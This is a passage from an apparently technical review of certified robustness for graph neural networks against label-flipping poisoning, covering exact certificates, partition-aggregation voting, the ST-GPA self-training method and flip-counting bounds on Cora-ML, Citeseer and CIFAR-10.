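GCN's certified ratio on Cora-ML drops by 31 percentage points as the budget rises from 5% to 10%, but by only two points from 20% to 30%. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, the ratio is 42.4% at a 10% budget and 42.0% at every budget from 15% to 30%. The plateau is weaker or absent on other graphs. On Citeseer, the ratio falls steadily from 41.6% at a 15% budget to 21.6% at 30%.

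Sabanayagam and colleagues leave open why the certified ratio plateaus, but the proportions of the predicted classes may explain much of it. Suppose the attacker flips enough labels from A to B that the network predicts B everywhere. Every prediction of A has changed, but the nodes already predicted as B keep their predictions. Changing those too would require flips from B to A, which work against the first set. Extra flips therefore achieve little until the budget is large enough for both, and the certified ratio stays near the share of the less common predicted class. Ratios slightly below one half are consistent with this explanation.

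It would also explain why raising the density of a synthetic graph can produce a plateau, and why the plateau is clearest on Polblogs, whose nodes have no features. In both cases, nodes of the same class are nearly indistinguishable to the network, so they tend to switch together.

The plateau offers little practical protection. Random guessing is right half the time with two equally common classes, so a network that keeps only 42% of its predictions is no longer useful. If the explanation is right, the plateau should be much lower with seven classes. On two-class Cora-ML, GCN's guarantee is strong at a 5% budget but close to chance at 10%.

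### Using the graph or the node's own features

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested how much the graph helps by varying its influence in APPNP and GCN. In APPNP, they changed the weight on each node's own class scores, and in GCN they multiplied all edge weights by a constant. On Cora-ML, relying more on the graph raised the certified ratio at small and medium budgets and lowered it at large ones. More edges and higher homophily had the same effect on synthetic graphs.

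Judging by the influence matrix, the likely reason is that averaging over neighbours connects a test node to more labelled nodes, so each label has less influence on the node's prediction. An MLP relies on the few labelled nodes with similar words, so an attacker can do more damage by changing one of their labels.

Other evidence favours the node's own features, though the advantage has no practical value. At a 50% budget, the MLP has the highest certified ratio in the table, and it also ranks first on Citeseer and the synthetic graph. But its ratio is below 20% on all three graphs, so the attacker can reverse most of its predictions.

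Kim and colleagues found that separate weights for the node itself made GraphSAGE far more accurate than GCN on heterophilous graphs. This finding is compatible with the certified ratios, because GraphSAGE already had this lead with correct labels, and a certified ratio measures only whether predictions change. Cora-ML is also homophilous, so a node's neighbours help to predict its label.

On Citeseer, a homophilous graph, GraphSAGE's certified ratio exceeds GCN's by 2 to 10 points at every budget from 5% to 50%. GraphSAGE also lost less accuracy than GCN there under uniform flips in the *EDN* study. On Cora-ML, GraphSAGE is behind GCN at 5% and slightly ahead from 10% to 20%.

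Two other design choices matter less consistently:

- **Normalisation.** GCN can weight neighbours by a plain average or by the degree-based fractions in its original formula. Which of them gives the higher certified ratio depends on the graph.
- **Depth.** Networks with two or four hidden layers generally had lower certified ratios than networks with one. Skip connections made GCN at least as robust at any given depth, but adding layers still did not help. An exception was a four-layer GCN on Cora-ML, which did better than a one-layer GCN at small budgets.

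### What exact certificates leave out

Gosch and colleagues put the method's practical limit at 100 to 200 training labels. With several classes, the number of yes-or-no variables grows in proportion to the number of classes, and the exact version was too slow for the full Cora-ML graph. A relaxed version took about 20 minutes per test node on that graph, and up to six hours in rare cases. On Citeseer, the relaxed version's results were almost identical to the exact ones.

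The proofs also apply to infinitely wide networks. The difference in output between a real network and an infinitely wide one shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the number of units in the real network's narrowest layer, but nobody has worked out the constants for these networks. We therefore can't tell from the theory how wide a network must be for the guarantees to hold, and a GCN with 16 hidden units has no guarantee.

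The tests did not include GAT, so the ranking doesn't show whether learned attention helps in the worst case. The method also only measures a network's robustness and doesn't improve it, though the results can help a designer choose between architectures.

### Voting among separately trained models

Voting changes how the classifier trains, and its proof applies to models of any width. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed the method for images in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Each of $k$ models trains on its own group of labels, as in the voting method for graphs described earlier, so $r$ flipped labels can change at most $r$ votes. Every model can also use all the images without their labels.

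The grouping must not depend on the labels, or flipping one label could move an example to another group and affect two models. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same labels always produce the same model.

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and suppose that a tie goes to the class with the lower number. The prediction cannot change under $r$ flips if

$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

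The formula divides by two because a flip can take a vote from the winner and give it to a rival. The term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 80 models vote, with 52 votes for class 3, 18 for class 1 and 10 for other classes. Class 1 would win a tie, so the formula gives $(52-19)/2=16.5$, which rounds down to 16. After 16 flips, class 3 still leads by at least 36 votes to 34. A seventeenth flip could make it 35 to 35, and class 1 would win.

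With $k$ groups, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee a prediction against more than $k/2$ flips, so stronger guarantees need more groups. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10 and certified half the test images against 392 flips, or 0.8% of the 50,000 labels, with 89.0% clean accuracy. As in the node-by-node certificates above, the attacker can use the full budget of flips separately against each test image.

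### Why scarce labels defeat plain voting

CIFAR-10 has enough labels to give each of the 1,000 models 50. Graph datasets usually have far fewer. Gosch and colleagues used 843 training labels on Cora-ML, six times the usual 140, but splitting them into 80 groups left only about ten labels in each. They set aside half of every group to choose the best training epoch, so each GCN had to learn seven classes from about five labels, with no examples of some classes.

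This explains the fall in accuracy from 78.8% for one GCN to about 40% for the vote. With 100 groups, accuracy was just over 20%. Weak models also disagree more often, which narrows the winning margin and weakens the guarantee for predictions that remain correct.

The earlier *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division to certify GNNs against altered edges, nodes and features, but does not cover flipped labels.

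### How ST-GPA fills in the missing labels

The remedy that Gosch and colleagues propose is called Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA). It gives each model many predicted labels in addition to its few recorded ones. The steps for each group are:

1. Label propagation spreads the group's recorded labels along the edges of the whole graph. ST-GPA adds the 50 highest-scoring nodes of each class to the group as new training labels.
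2. A GNN trains on the larger set, and ST-GPA adds its 50 most confident predictions for each class.
3. A final GNN trains on all these labels and casts the group's vote.

A hash of each node's features decides which group its label joins, so label flips can't change the grouping. The groups also never exchange predicted labels, so one wrong label can spread to many predicted labels within its own group but affects only one vote.

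Starting with label propagation rather than the GNN gave the best results on all the citation networks tested. Label propagation has no weights to learn and can use the graph immediately, while a GNN has to learn thousands of weights, which is difficult with so few labels.

With 80 groups on Cora-ML, ST-GPA raised clean accuracy from about 40% to about 80%. It reached a similar level with GCN, GAT and APPNP as the voting models, so this kind of proof extends to GAT. Voting therefore does not lower GCN's accuracy on clean labels in this set-up, but the single GCN is a weak baseline, with only eight hidden units and untuned settings. A single APPNP scored 85.1% on the same labels.

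Training took 6.4 seconds per group on an older graphics card, or under nine minutes for all 80. On OGBN-ArXiv, which has 169,343 nodes, it took 41 seconds per group.

### How many flips voting can withstand

The limit of $k/2$ flips has a simple consequence for the corruption rate. If each of the $k$ groups has $\ell$ labels, there are $k\ell$ labels in total, so the largest share that voting can withstand is

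$$\frac{k/2}{k\ell}=\frac{1}{2\ell}.$$

The highest corruption rate the guarantee can cover depends only on the number of labels per group. It is at most 5% with ten labels per group, 10% with five and 25% with two. Larger datasets therefore allow more flipped labels but not a higher corruption rate, unless each model can learn from fewer labels.

On Cora-ML with 80 groups, the limit is 40 flips, or 4.7% of the 843 labels. On Pubmed with 500 groups, the limit is 250 flips, or 4.2% of the 5,915 labels. On the usual Cora set-up with 140 labels, 14 groups of ten labels could withstand at most seven flips.

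These limits apply only to a unanimous vote, and most predictions have smaller margins. Gosch and colleagues report certified accuracy at flip budgets of 5% and 10% on two-class Cora-ML, where they could compare ST-GPA with the exact certificate. Tests with the exact certificate use only 20 to 40 labels, so these budgets allow one to four flips.

| Method | 5% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
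|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 36.2 ± 1.4 |
| Exact certificate | 68.7 ± 6.8 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

The methods are about equal at 5%, given the large variation in ST-GPA's result, and ST-GPA is slightly ahead at 10%. It does this with networks of ordinary size, but at 10% only 36% of its test predictions are both correct and certified, even though the task has just two classes.

Accuracy under a real attack can be higher than the guarantee. With 80 groups on seven-class Cora-ML, ST-GPA can't certify any prediction at a 5% budget, because 42 flips exceed the limit of 40. Yet an undefended GCN scored 76.6% at 5% under the strong two-class linear attack of Lingam and colleagues, though with fewer labels. Measuring how ST-GPA performs in practice would require attacking its labels. The only actual attack that Gosch and colleagues report uses false edges, and they designed it for a single GCN.

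ST-GPA also needs homophily, because label propagation assumes that linked nodes share a class. On synthetic graphs, its label certificates began to improve on plain voting when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and were strong above 70%. Cora, at 81%, is well within that range, but most heterophilous graphs fall below it.

### Counting the flips that each model can withstand

The voting theorem assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote seven to three for class A, and A wins ties. The theorem certifies the result against two flips, because changing three votes would give B the lead. If every model that voted for A needs three flips to change its vote, the attacker needs nine flips to change the result, so it is safe against eight.

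*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) computes such counts for very wide networks and combines them into a guarantee for the vote. On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image was then certified against 219 label flips with ten groups, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups of the same kind of model. The advantage depends on the models, since Levine and Feizi reached 392 with 1,000 groups using different classifiers.

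To get the counts quickly, they simplify the exact certificate. If $C$ is small enough that

$$C\sum_j|\Theta_{ij}|\le 1$$

for every labelled node $i$, no training score can exceed 1 in size. By the conditions given earlier, every weight $\alpha_i$ can then equal $C$, whatever the labels are. Labels no longer affect the weights, so with two classes the prediction is simply the sign of $\sum_i\tilde y_i\Theta_{ti}$.

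The worst flips can now be found by sorting the labels by their contributions to the predicted class, instead of solving an integer program. Suppose five labelled nodes contribute 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, for a total of 2.2. Flipping the first label subtracts twice its contribution and leaves 0.4. Also flipping the second leaves −1.0 and changes the prediction, so the prediction is safe against one flip but not two. The method scales to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

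This shortcut also let Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify a single network trained on all the labels. In their tests, such a network had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among networks of the same type. On CIFAR-10, some of its predictions were still certified against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the total.

That finding could matter more for graphs than for images, because using a single network avoids splitting scarce labels between several. The same shortcut works for a squared loss, where the contributions come from a matrix with the same form as the linear GCN's influence matrix. An experimenter could therefore certify a linear GCN on all 843 Cora-ML labels by computing this matrix and sorting its entries, without needing infinite width. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested only images. The strong regularisation that makes a network easier to certify can also lower its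 clean accuracy.
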